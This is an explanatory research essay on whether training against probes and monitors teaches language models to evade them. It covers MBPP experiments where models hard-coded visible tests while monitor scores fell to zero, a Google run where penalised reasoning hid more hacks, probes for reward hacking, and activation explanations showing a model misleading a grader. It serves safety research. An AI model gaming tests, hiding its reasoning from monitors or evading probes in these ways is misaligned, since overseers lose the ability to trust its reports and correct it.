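These experiments bear on a dispute about whether developers should use internal readings in training. In 2025, Zvi Mowshowitz argued against the practice, calling it "the most forbidden technique". He wrote that developers should never train on the results of a tool they use to detect misbehavior, because the model may learn to defeat the tool. *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* quotes and agrees with this argument, but points out that human compassion seems to work in a similar way. People can feel rewarded merely by believing that a distant friend is happy, which suggests that the brain's reward system responds to some of the brain's own internal states.

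*The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* defends using a probe in the reward, as long as no gradient flows through the probe. Drawing on work by Taufeeque and colleagues, it argues that such a reward only makes sampled answers more or less likely, and doesn't directly train the model to write the same answer with different activations. If the model learns to evade the probe, it should therefore do so mainly by changing its text, which people and other models can read. For example, it might describe a hard-coded solution as a sensible engineering decision.

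The post does not claim that this removes all pressure. Models have learned to fool monitors that read their written reasoning, even though developers don't send gradients through those monitors either. Activations can also drift away from a probe during ordinary reinforcement learning, even when the probe's score isn't penalized. In one experiment designed to produce evasion, part of the effect remained even when the text was identical. The post attributes this partly to the task, which offered no honest way to earn a high reward, whereas the model found an honest way to do so in Countdown.

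Goodfire's earlier *Features as Rewards* supports the defenders' case. The company used probes as rewards to reduce hallucinations and could still use the probes as monitors afterward.

One reader, commenting on Nanda's (2026) essay *It is reasonable to research how to use model internals in training*, predicted that a model rewarded through a probe would quickly learn to think in ways that don't trigger it. The same reader suspected that reinforcement learning could be worse than training with a direct gradient through the probe, because the gradient would probably break only that probe, while a model that learned to evade it through rewards might evade others too.

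Fel and colleagues' results count against the first prediction, at least over 50 to 150 updates, and mostly count against the second too. When the reward came from the frozen copy, the original probes for Llama stayed within 0.03 AUROC of the control run at every layer, but those for Mistral lost more in the final layers.

But short runs cannot rule out slow evasion. Suppose 0.1% of answers contain cheating that the probe misses, and each update increases the odds of such an answer by 5%. These answers would make up 1.1% of the total after 50 updates, which a small sample could easily miss, and 60% after 150. This growth doesn't require a gradient through the probe, only that the missed answers receive more reward than the others.

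The design of the probe also matters. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) describes early experiments with simple probes that averaged over a whole response or read only its last token. These probes were very sensitive to length, and the model easily evaded them as its responses grew during training. With an average, for instance, if ten tokens score 5 and the other 90 score 0, the mean is 0.5, but adding 900 more tokens that score 0 lowers it to 0.05. The Countdown experiment instead used the highest score, which would be 5 in both cases because extra text cannot lower it.

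Nanda takes a position between the two camps. He finds a probe used without a gradient less worrying, though he thinks training could still break it. How much harder that would be is, in his view, an empirical question. He worries more about refitting the probe regularly during training, because this could teach a model to represent concepts in ways that no simple probe can read. If developers keep the training probe fixed, he expects they can probably fit a new one afterward.

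The evidence on refitting is mixed. In Fel and colleagues' toy network, removing a feature at least once every ten steps pushed the feature into a nonlinear code. In the language models, Fel's and Libon's teams both refitted the probe after every update, and new linear probes still worked. However, Fel's team removed the feature's linear form completely from the toy network and trained it for 6,000 steps, far longer than the language models were trained.

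Another commenter on Nanda's essay thinks the main issue is whether developers have a detector they did not use in training. Developers who train on behavior can still check the model's written reasoning and its activations. If they train on activations and the bad behavior disappears, the model may have improved or its activations may have become misleading, and they have fewer ways left to tell which. Nanda replies that "internals" covers many tools, and that a nonlinear probe or a probe for a different concept might still work when a linear one fails. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* also recommends keeping some measures out of training, but adds that these must not fail in the same cases as the measure used in training, and that researchers do not yet know how strongly different monitors are correlated.

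## Low monitor scores with honest and dishonest code

Zhou and Tao trained models under a monitor and used hidden tests, which they kept out of training, to check whether the models' programs worked. Models with the same monitor score behaved very differently.

The monitors behind this result made the model write extra programs to estimate how early it settles on its answer, so they were not internal health metrics. A second case, from Google, concerns the reasoning a model writes before it answers, which is also text. Both are relevant because training acted directly on the measure and researchers also counted the unwanted behavior, which the studies of entropy control did not do.

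### One visible test and two hidden ones

The model was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the problems came from MBPP, a public collection of short Python exercises. Each problem has one visible test and two hidden ones, and a program earns the reward by passing the visible test. Suppose the task is to double a number and the visible test requires f(2) = 4. A program that always returns 4 earns the full reward but fails hidden tests such as f(3) = 6 and f(5) = 10.

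Training lasted 120 steps. Zhou and Tao then tested 128 programs from each trained model. Without a monitor, 98.4% were hacks, meaning they passed the visible test but failed a hidden one, and none passed all three tests. People read 126 of these hacks and found that 82% hard-coded the answer to the visible test.

The labels are imperfect. A program that squares its input also passes f(2) = 4 and fails the hidden tests, but this could be an ordinary mistake. A program with enough hard-coded answers could pass all three tests. The labels are still good enough to distinguish a model that almost always hacks from one that often solves the problem.

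### How early the model settles on an answer

The model has to write at least 200 characters of reasoning before its program. Hard-coding needs no reasoning, because the visible test already contains the answer. If the model can produce its final program after only a small part of its reasoning, that is a sign of a shortcut.

To measure this, Zhou and Tao cut the reasoning off after 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 90% of its length. At each cut they made the model write a program immediately, four times over. If cⱼ is the share of these four programs that match the final one exactly, apart from spacing, the commitment score is

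ψ = Σⱼ wⱼcⱼ

The weights come from the area under the curve of c and add up to 1. For these five cuts they are about 0.09, 0.25, 0.31, 0.25 and 0.09. If the shares are 0, 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 1, the score is 0.56. A version that uses only the cut at 25% takes about a fifth of the extra computation.

They also tested a linear probe on the activations at layer 29 and a language model that judged the text. All four monitors first had to rank 128 hacks above 128 programs that passed the hidden tests. These programs came from the later part of the run without a monitor:

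| Monitor | AUROC | 95% interval | Mean score for hacks | Mean score for programs that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation probe | 0.775 | 0.658 to 0.893 | 0.80 | 0.46 |
| Commitment, five cuts | 0.751 | 0.645 to 0.868 | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Commitment, one cut | 0.732 | 0.628 to 0.850 | 0.96 | 0.58 |
| Language-model judge | 0.505 | 0.415 to 0.589 | 0.96 | 0.95 |

To be used in training, a monitor needed an AUROC of at least 0.65 and an interval entirely above 0.5. The judge failed, and the other three passed. None of the three was a strong detector, since each misranked about a quarter of the pairs. The probe also had an advantage over the commitment scores, which required no fitting, because its makers had fitted it to other programs from the same set it was scoring.

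### Six runs with a median of zero

Zhou and Tao trained three models with each monitor, changing only the random seed. For the two commitment scores, the results at the end of training were:

| Score used in training | Seed | Median score | Hacks | Passed all tests | Failed the visible test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1.000 | 98.4% | 0.0% | 1.6% |
| Five cuts | 0 | 0.000 | 15.6% | 42.2% | 42.2% |
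| Five cuts | 1 | 0.000 | 93.8% | 0.8% | 5.5% |
| Five cuts | 2 | 0.000 | 88.3% | 3.1% | 8.6% |
| One cut | 0 | 0.000 | 93.0% | 0.8% | 6.2% |
| One cut | 1 | 0.000 | 13.3% | 30.5% | 56.2% |
| One cut | 2 | 0.000 | 9.4% | 34.4% | 56.2% |

The median monitor score was zero in all six runs, while the share of hacks ranged from 9.4% to 93.8%. In three of the runs, the model kept using the shortcut despite the zero median. A team that saw the score fall from 1 to 0 would probably still conclude that the monitor had worked.

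The mean score was no better a guide. With five cuts, it was between 0.014 and 0.019 in all three runs. With one cut, the worst run, which was almost all hacks, had the lowest mean at 0.020, compared with 0.127 and 0.154 in the other two.

The reward would not have revealed the hacks either. More than 90% of programs passed the visible test in the three runs dominated by hacks, compared with 44% to 58% in the others. The dishonest models therefore looked as good as the honest ones, or better, on both numbers used in training. Reasoning length also did not separate the two groups, averaging 365 to 513 characters in the runs with few hacks and 423 to 548 in the runs with many.

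Only the hidden tests distinguished the three better runs from the other three. In the better runs, 70% to 79% of the programs that passed the visible test also passed the hidden ones, compared with at most 3.4% in the others. Zhou and Tao also read 90 programs from the better runs that had failed the visible test, and judged 88 of them to be real attempts at a general solution, so these models had not stopped hacking by giving up on the task.

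The three runs that had not switched to hacking by step 120 might have done so later. All the monitored runs began with a mixture of working programs and hacks. Zhou and Tao date the switch from the first of five consecutive steps in which fewer than 10% of programs passed the hidden tests. It came at step 54 without a monitor and at steps 40, 54 and 96 in the three commitment-score runs that went wrong. The run that switched at step 96 would have counted as a success if training had stopped at step 90.

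### A penalty that makes low scores cheap

The score reached zero so uniformly partly because of how the penalty worked. As in the Countdown experiment, each program's penalty depends on how its score compares with the rest of its group, but here only scores above the group's mean cost anything. If μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's eight scores, a program with score ψ has the reward

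R − max(0, (ψ − μ)/σ)

If four programs score 1 and four score 0, each program that scored 1 loses about 1 point. If those four score 0.01 instead of 1, they lose just as much, so the pressure toward lower scores continues however low the scores already are. If all eight have the same score, none loses anything, whether that score is 0 or 1.

Zhou and Tao acknowledge that a near-zero reading is easy to reach under this penalty, but the penalty does not explain why the same reading accompanied such different behavior.

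This design also made the training log uninformative. The log kept the penalties but not the raw scores. Dividing by σ had already removed the level of the score from the penalties, and their average was between 0.17 and 0.26 in all six runs. The raw scores exist only for the end of training, so nobody can check whether changes in them during training would have revealed the hacking, as the rise and fall of entropy does in the refusal example.

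A score can also be zero for reasons unrelated to honesty. The comparison counts only exact text matches, and a longer program has many equally good versions. The median program had 20 to 31 tokens in the runs with few hacks, compared with 11 to 18 in the others, so exact matches were less likely in the runs with few hacks. The one-cut score is also coarse because it uses only four samples. Even if the model would write its final program 16% of the time from that point, the score would be zero half the time.

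### Three seeds and a weak KL penalty

Three seeds per commitment score are enough to show that the same monitor score can accompany both honest and dishonest code, since this takes only one run of each kind, but too few to show how often either happens or which commitment score works better. Even if all three runs with one commitment score had turned to hacking and none of the three with the other had, a split that clean would occur 10% of the time if the choice of score made no difference, because it accounts for 2 of the 20 ways to choose three runs out of six.

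The results also depended on randomness that the seed did not control. The first one-cut run with seed 0 collapsed until no program passed even the visible test. Zhou and Tao discarded it and ran the same seed again, and this time the model learned to hack.

The KL penalty was also very weak. Its coefficient was 0.0001, so a model that moved 100 nats away from the reference would lose only 0.01 in reward. The set-up comes from experiments by Taufeeque and colleagues, in which hacking was common at this setting and honest solutions appeared when the KL penalty and the monitor's penalty were both large enough. The six runs therefore used settings that were likely to produce hacking.

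Commitment scores also differ from internal metrics, which limits the comparison. The closest internal metric is entropy, which also depends on what the model might write next. But Zhou and Tao do not report norm, entropy or energy, so their experiment cannot show whether internal metrics would have stayed normal as hacking spread.

A useful score can stop being useful once training acts on it. Before training, the commitment scores ranked hacks above working programs more often than not. This applies most directly to metrics in the reward or the loss. A metric that engineers only watch, as on the customer-service dashboard, might stay informative for longer.

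### The probe that read the wrong token

The activation probe also gave very low scores, and all three models trained with it learned to hack, in 95.3% to 96.9% of their programs. This resulted from a mismatch in the measurement, so these are not three more cases of a model learning to satisfy its monitor.

In the offline test, the probe read the activation at the end of the program. During training, the software first added a fixed question about whether the model had responded truthfully, followed by the answer "Yes", and the probe read the activation at the last token of that exchange. The probe's score there was about 0.000000001 from the first recorded step to the last.

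A score that low leaves training almost nothing to work with. The probe turns a weighted sum u of the activation's entries into a score between 0 and 1:

q = 1 / (1 + e^(−u))

For q to be one billionth, u must be about −20.7. The penalty in the reward is then a billionth of a point, compared with 0.5 for a badly formatted answer. The gradient through the probe is just as small, because the slope of q with respect to u is q(1 − q). The probe therefore had almost no influence on the model through either the reward or the gradient, so these runs were close to training without any monitor.

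A gamed monitor starts out informative, and training then lowers its score while the behavior stays. A broken monitor reads normal whatever the model does, even before training. The two look the same at the end of training, but only the gamed monitor is evidence about optimization. The probe runs here don't show whether a working probe would have prevented hacking, though working probes almost eliminated cheating in the Countdown experiment by Fel and colleagues.

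The five-cut commitment score could still register high values. Zhou and Tao applied it to the three models trained with the probe, whose training did not pressure them to delay commitment, and the median was 1.0 for each model.

*HACKTRACE* (2026) documents a gamed monitor more completely because it followed one through training. The study trained Qwen3-8B on programming problems and penalized the score of a simple monitor based on word frequencies. By step 240, this monitor's AUROC on programs that passed the visible test had fallen from 0.96 to 0.14, and 46% of those programs were cheating. Such a decline is not inevitable, since a penalty from a different monitor in the same study brought cheating to 0.0% late in training, although at half the strength it did worse than a penalty based on self-reports.

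Moving the probe back to the end of the program would have fixed the fault, but its average score still wouldn't have been a reliable guide. When Zhou and Tao applied the probe there after training, the three probe-trained models had mean scores of 0.58 to 0.68, fairly close to the 0.75 for the model trained without a monitor. But the five-cut model with seed 2, which hacked 88.3% of the time, had a mean of only 0.25, and the five-cut model with seed 0, which hacked 15.6% of the time, had a mean of 0.54.

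Since the probe did so little, its three runs can serve as extra comparisons for the commitment scores. All four runs without a working monitor turned to hacking, compared with three of the six that used a commitment score. The scores may have helped, but if seven of the ten runs were going to hack regardless, there was still a one-in-six chance that these four would all be among them.

An internal health metric can break in the same way. Suppose a team wants to log the activation norm in a model with 4,096 dimensions, but the team's code reads the activation just after RMS normalization instead of just before it. If all the learned gains are 1, the log will show a norm of about 64 for every token, as constant as the norms in nGPT.

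### A penalty on written reasoning at Google

Google found a related effect in a model's written reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty meant to discourage shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's reasoning. The run was small and was not part of Argon or any other production model. The figures come from a passage in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

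During training, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while solution features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone who counted only the hacking-related words would have thought the model was cheating much less.

If we treat those features as a count of hacks, for every 100 hacks at the start of training there were 126 at the end. Silent hacks rose from about 11 to 46, while acknowledged hacks fell from about 89 to 80, a drop of about a tenth and far smaller than the drop in the vocabulary. At the end of training, the model still mentioned nearly two thirds of its hacks in its reasoning, so reading the reasoning would still have been useful even though the word count had become misleading.

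Google compared this run with a similar one made after developers had hidden the reasoning. In that run, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the change in wording. Dragan and Popa cite the episode as an example of why Google does not penalize what its models write in their reasoning. The comparison is weaker evidence that the penalty caused the 26% increase in hacking, because ordinary training on a flawed reward could also produce that increase.

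Written reasoning is even less like an internal health metric than a commitment score is. It consists of words the model outputs, so a penalty can change it directly by making some words less likely. The norm of an activation isn't tied to word choice as directly, and it might respond to a similar penalty more slowly, or in a way that damages the text. The same penalty might also hide less in a model with weaker control over its written reasoning. Cheng points out that Gemini models tend to have more of this control than OpenAI's models do.

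## Whether more or different measurements close the gap

Adding general metrics would help little, since even 100 of them would leave 3,996 of an activation's 4,096 dimensions free. Developers can do better by designing a measurement for the behavior they worry about, reading more of the activation, changing the activation to see what happens, or testing what the model does.

### Probes for reward hacking

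Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes probes for one unwanted behavior, reward hacking. The company ran three of the most capable open models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, on three common benchmarks for AI agents. It counted reward hacking in 50% to 96% of attempts, depending on the model and the benchmark. Its broad definition includes copying a solution from memory when told to solve the problem, but also reasoning about hidden tests and recognizing an evaluation. Zhou and Tao used a much narrower definition, so their rates are not comparable with these.

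The signal is a direction in the activations, which Goodfire found by comparing average activations on simple, artificial code examples. The internet text that activated it most strongly included a passage about computers that manufacturers design to be fast only during speed tests, and another about a neural network that cheated by hiding information in an image. Neither passage is code, so the direction seems to represent something more general than the examples used to find it. The probes also detected reward hacking that language models missed when they read the written reasoning.

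A linear probe takes very little compute. For an activation with 4,096 entries, it needs 4,096 multiplications per token, while a model with 8 billion weights needs about 8 billion, so the probe adds less than a millionth to the computation. Goodfire considers a second language model too slow and expensive for judging everything. A recent investigation at Anthropic covered 481 million transcripts, which would come to nearly a trillion tokens at 2,000 tokens each. Developers can also combine probes with model judges. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes internal monitoring that starts with activation probes, followed by a reviewing model, an investigating agent, automated investigation and finally people.

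The share of alarms that are real depends on how common hacking is. Suppose a probe catches 90% of hacks and also flags 5% of honest attempts. If half of 1,000 attempts are hacks, it raises 475 alarms, and 95% of them are real. If one attempt in 1,000 is a hack, it raises about 51 alarms, and about 2% are real. A probe that works well on benchmarks where hacking is common could therefore produce mostly false alarms in everyday use.

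A probe adds one equation to the dimension count. Suppose an activation has two entries and the first carries the signal for cheating. If the norm is 5, the activation can be anywhere on a circle that includes (5, 0) and (−5, 0). If a probe also measures the first entry as 3, only (3, 4) and (3, −4) remain. Both have the same cheating signal, but they can differ in anything that depends on the second entry. The probe is useful because it constrains a direction that matters for cheating, but other behaviors can still vary.

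Goodfire suggests using the probes to pause a run when a hack is in progress, and to find broken or impossible tasks so that developers can fix them before training continues. The company is still researching whether this can keep models from learning to hack. Even fixing tasks somewhat favors hacks that the probe misses. If models hack 100 tasks and developers fix only the 90 where the probe detects it, training will reward hacking only on the other 10, where the probe missed it.

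*RL-Obfuscation* (Gupta and Jenner, 2025) found that some monitors stayed effective under reinforcement learning and others did not, depending on how they pooled scores over tokens. In experiments by Fel and colleagues, the original probes stayed fairly accurate when the reward came from a frozen copy. However, these probes detected forbidden file requests and harmful answers, which may be easier to recognize than the many forms of reward hacking.

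### Describing an activation in words

A probe can only find what its makers were looking for. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained pairs of language models at Anthropic to describe activations without being told what to look for. One model, the verbalizer, receives an activation and writes an explanation of up to about 500 tokens. The other, the reconstructor, sees only the explanation and tries to reproduce the activation. If h is the original and ĥ the reconstruction, training minimizes the average of

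‖h − ĥ‖²

The reconstructor learns through ordinary gradients. The verbalizer learns through reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for a smaller error.

This objective does not require the text to make sense, so training could in principle produce a private code between the two models. To discourage this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first fine-tuned both models on readable summaries and added a KL penalty during training. Some early runs without the fine-tuning produced garbled text even as the reconstructions improved. When the models had been fine-tuned, paraphrasing an explanation, shuffling its points or translating it into French made the reconstruction only slightly worse, which suggests that most of the information is in the ordinary meaning of the words.

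The reconstructions explained 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations. At 70%, the typical distance between an activation and its reconstruction is √0.3, or 55%, of its typical distance from the average activation. An explanation therefore narrows the region where the activation can lie, but the remaining error can point in any direction. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a 500-token explanation can hold at most about 8,300 bits, while an activation of 4,096 16-bit numbers takes up 65,536. The method also scales every activation to length one before explaining it, so a norm monitor would still add information that the explanation lacks.

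### What the explanations found in audits

Before releasing Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.6, the team used the explanations to investigate why early versions sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case the model replied in Russian to a prompt that mentioned vodka, but the explanations referred to Russian before that word appeared, and replacing it with "champagne" did not change the reply's language. The team suspected that some training examples paired a translated prompt with an untranslated answer, and later found such examples. An unusual norm or entropy might have revealed a problem, but would not have identified its cause.

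In another test, the researchers rigged a calculation tool to return 492 when the correct answer was 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The explanations suggested that it had worked out 491 before calling the tool, and a separate method for tracing the model's computations supported this. In a training transcript from Claude Mythos Preview, a later model, the instructions forbade macros, but the model used one and added a variable stating that it had not. The explanations described the variable as a way to mislead a grader, although the model's written output contained no such reasoning.

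Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also looked for signs that Opus 4.6 recognized when it was being tested. They explained the activations at 50 random tokens in each transcript and flagged the transcript if any explanation referred to an evaluation. They flagged more than 5% of transcripts in 10 of 16 evaluations, including seven in which the model never mentioned being tested. They also flagged two of 50 ordinary coding transcripts, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.

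These percentages depend heavily on the rule. One explanation out of 50 is enough to flag a transcript, so an error rate of 0.1% per explanation would flag about 5% of transcripts. The rule can also miss cases. In a scenario where the model could blackmail an engineer, the explanations showed less awareness than the model's own writing, apparently because few of the 50 tokens came from the relevant passage. The researchers recommend using the numbers to compare evaluations, not to estimate what the model believes.

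Another test used a model that other researchers had trained to exploit supposed flaws in reward models and to hide that it was doing so. AI agents that could read the explanations sometimes worked out the underlying cause without access to the training data. Explanations from a layer just before the model's midpoint mentioned reward models, but those from a layer two thirds of the way through mentioned only some of the individual flaws.

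### False explanations and their cost

The explanations contained many false statements about the text the model had read. For a passage on Korean history, one explanation named a historical source that the passage did not mention. Claims about the general theme were more reliable than claims about names or quotations. Claims that recurred at several tokens were also more likely to be true. The rate of false statements stayed roughly the same throughout training, although the reconstructions improved.

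People can check a claim about the text by reading the text, but they cannot check a claim about what the model is thinking this way. The verbalizer is a language model, so it could infer something plausible that the activation does not contain, or omit information that it cannot put into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore use explanations as a source of hypotheses and test the important hypotheses with other methods.

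The method also takes a lot of compute. For Gemma-3-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, the reinforcement learning stage took 1.5 days on 16 high-end processors. Explaining every token in a 10,000-token transcript means generating about 5 million tokens. The researchers consider longer transcripts impractical to cover in full, and they rule out explaining every token during a large reinforcement learning run. Their studies used the explanations to audit models, not to reward them, so the results do not show how reliable the explanations would be under training pressure.

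### When recording is not enough

Probes and verbalizers only read activations. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that reading some of a network's units can leave the others undetermined no matter how long the recording lasts, while setting the value of one unit can determine them.

One of their examples is a network of five units, each with a value of 1 or −1. At every step, each unit's new value is the product of the other four units' current values, but sometimes with the wrong sign. If a unit is right with probability p, its fidelity is a = 2p − 1, which is 1 for a unit that is always right and 0 for one that is right half the time. An observer can record only units 1, 2 and 3.

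Let s₁ to s₅ be the current values, and let z be 1 when a unit is right and −1 when it is wrong. The hidden units then follow

new s₄ = z₄ · s₁s₂s₃ · s₅

new s₅ = z₅ · s₁s₂s₃ · s₄

The three recorded units depend on the hidden ones only through the product w = s₄s₅, because each recorded unit multiplies both hidden values. Multiplying the two equations gives

new w = z₄z₅ · (s₁s₂s₃)² · s₄s₅ = z₄z₅ · w

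since the square is always 1. The average of z₄z₅ is a₄a₅, so starting from a known state, every recording of units 1 to 3 depends on the hidden fidelities only through their product.

He and colleagues compare two networks in which that product is 0.32. In network A, the hidden units are right 70% and 90% of the time, and in network B 75% and 82%. The lower rows of the table follow from their settings when all five units start at 1, the network takes two steps, and any intervention happens between the steps:

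| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity of unit 4 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Fidelity of unit 5 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Product | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Chance that units 1 to 3 all end at 1, no intervention | 21.1% | 21.1% |
| Same chance after setting unit 4 to 1 | 26.4% | 24.7% |
| Same chance after setting unit 5 to 1 | 22.0% | 23.1% |

When He and colleagues computed the distributions of recordings one to four steps long, the results for the two networks differed only by rounding error. Setting unit 4 to 1 makes the networks distinguishable because w then equals s₅, so the next values of the recorded units depend on the fidelity of unit 5 alone.

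Recording supplies only one equation, a₄a₅ = 0.32, for two unknown numbers. The level set is the curve of all pairs that satisfy this equation, and a longer recording doesn't rule out any of them. The intervention supplies a second equation. If it shows that a₅ is 0.80, then a₄ must be 0.32/0.80 = 0.40.

The observer still has to repeat the experiment many times, because the chances differ by less than two percentage points. He and colleagues prove that establishing a claim with an error probability of at most α takes an average of at least

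log(1/α) / D

trials, where D measures how much information one trial gives against the closest alternative. If A is the true network, B is the only alternative and the observer always sets unit 4, D is the KL divergence between the two distributions of results, about 0.0022. At α = 0.05, the bound is about 1,350 trials.

Recording one of the hidden units along with units 1 to 3, instead of intervening, would also have distinguished networks A and B, because a recording of two steps can determine the fidelity of a single hidden unit. Units 1 to 3 behave identically in both networks, so the difference between the networks matters only if something later acts on one hidden unit separately, as further training might.

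### Interventions on language models

He and colleagues also intervened on five language models that refused 65% to 91% of harmful requests. Removing one direction from the activations reduced refusals to at most 1.4%, and adding a direction made the models refuse at least 94.5% of harmless requests. These experiments show that refusal depends on a direction, whereas a probe could have shown only that the direction accompanies refusal. Establishing that removing some direction had the required effect took only 120 to 200 test queries per model.

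Other claims took more work to check. The researchers tested whether a few attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, are enough to carry the answer to a simple task. They confirmed 220 of 223 such claims, using between 32 and 45,000 interventions for each. Finding the heads to test had taken another 8 million interventions on stored activations. When a claim was false by half a percentage point, measuring the heads on only 100 prompts led to the wrong conclusion 38% of the time.

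An intervention can also reveal a change that does not affect behavior. In one training run of Pythia-160m, a small language model, accuracy on a grammar-like task of picking the right name stayed between 94% and 100% from step 20,000 onward. Over the same period, the share of prompts on which the best single head carried the answer fell from a peak of 93% to 29%. An alarm based on that share would have gone off even though the model performed the task as well as before.

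### Tests and metrics that stay out of training

A behavioral test rules out models that fail it, whatever their internal state, without fixing any direction in the activations. This is why two hidden tests per problem could distinguish Zhou and Tao's models when the monitor scores could not. But someone has to write and run the tests, and a finite set of them doesn't show how a model behaves on other inputs.

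The test also must not be used to choose between models. Suppose a team saves 20 checkpoints that all cheat on 5% of prompts, and tests each on 100 new prompts. There is a 53% chance that at least one checkpoint will cheat at most once. If the team releases the checkpoint with the best result, it may report a cheating rate of 1% or less when the true rate is 5%. Selecting the best score makes that score misleading even though no gradient or reward has used the test. Testing the chosen checkpoint again on fresh prompts would correct the estimate.

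A team that keeps a good measure out of training can't use it to improve the model. In the Countdown experiment, penalizing a meaningful direction almost eliminated cheating, and a team that reserved its probe for monitoring would have needed another way to reduce the cheating. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) describes the same trade-off for written reasoning. Supervising the reasoning during training might improve safety but make it less useful for monitoring, and the brief acknowledges that future research could still favor supervision.

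*Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, is a report from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) that draws on interviews with 25 experts. It advises developers to track and report changes in the properties that oversight relies on, to preserve those properties when they design systems, and to invest in newer methods as fallbacks. To track internal metrics this way, developers could keep a fixed set of labeled text, measure each probe's AUROC on it after every stage of training, and report any decline even if the dashboard looks normal.

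The advice does not treat any one measurement as sufficient. Taylor's summary of *Loss of Oversight* (2026) describes monitoring actions alone as a minimum that works when harmful actions are obvious. Developers are starting to use linear probes in some products, but more advanced methods for reading internal states are not yet mature enough to replace other forms of oversight. Models can also recognize behavioral tests and behave differently during them, which already threatens the validity of some audits. The natural language explanations could help by showing which tests a model recognizes. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to be more realistic, signs of recognition became rarer or stayed the same in all of them, though some differences were within the noise.

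AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what a system is doing and whether it works as intended, using its actions, outputs and other evidence. It warns that the limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood. Since publishing *Loss of Oversight* in May, AISI has tracked the properties that monitorability depends on in its pre-release tests of frontier models. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated. A monitor that worked on one model therefore needs to be tested again on its successor, even if the two models produce the same readings.
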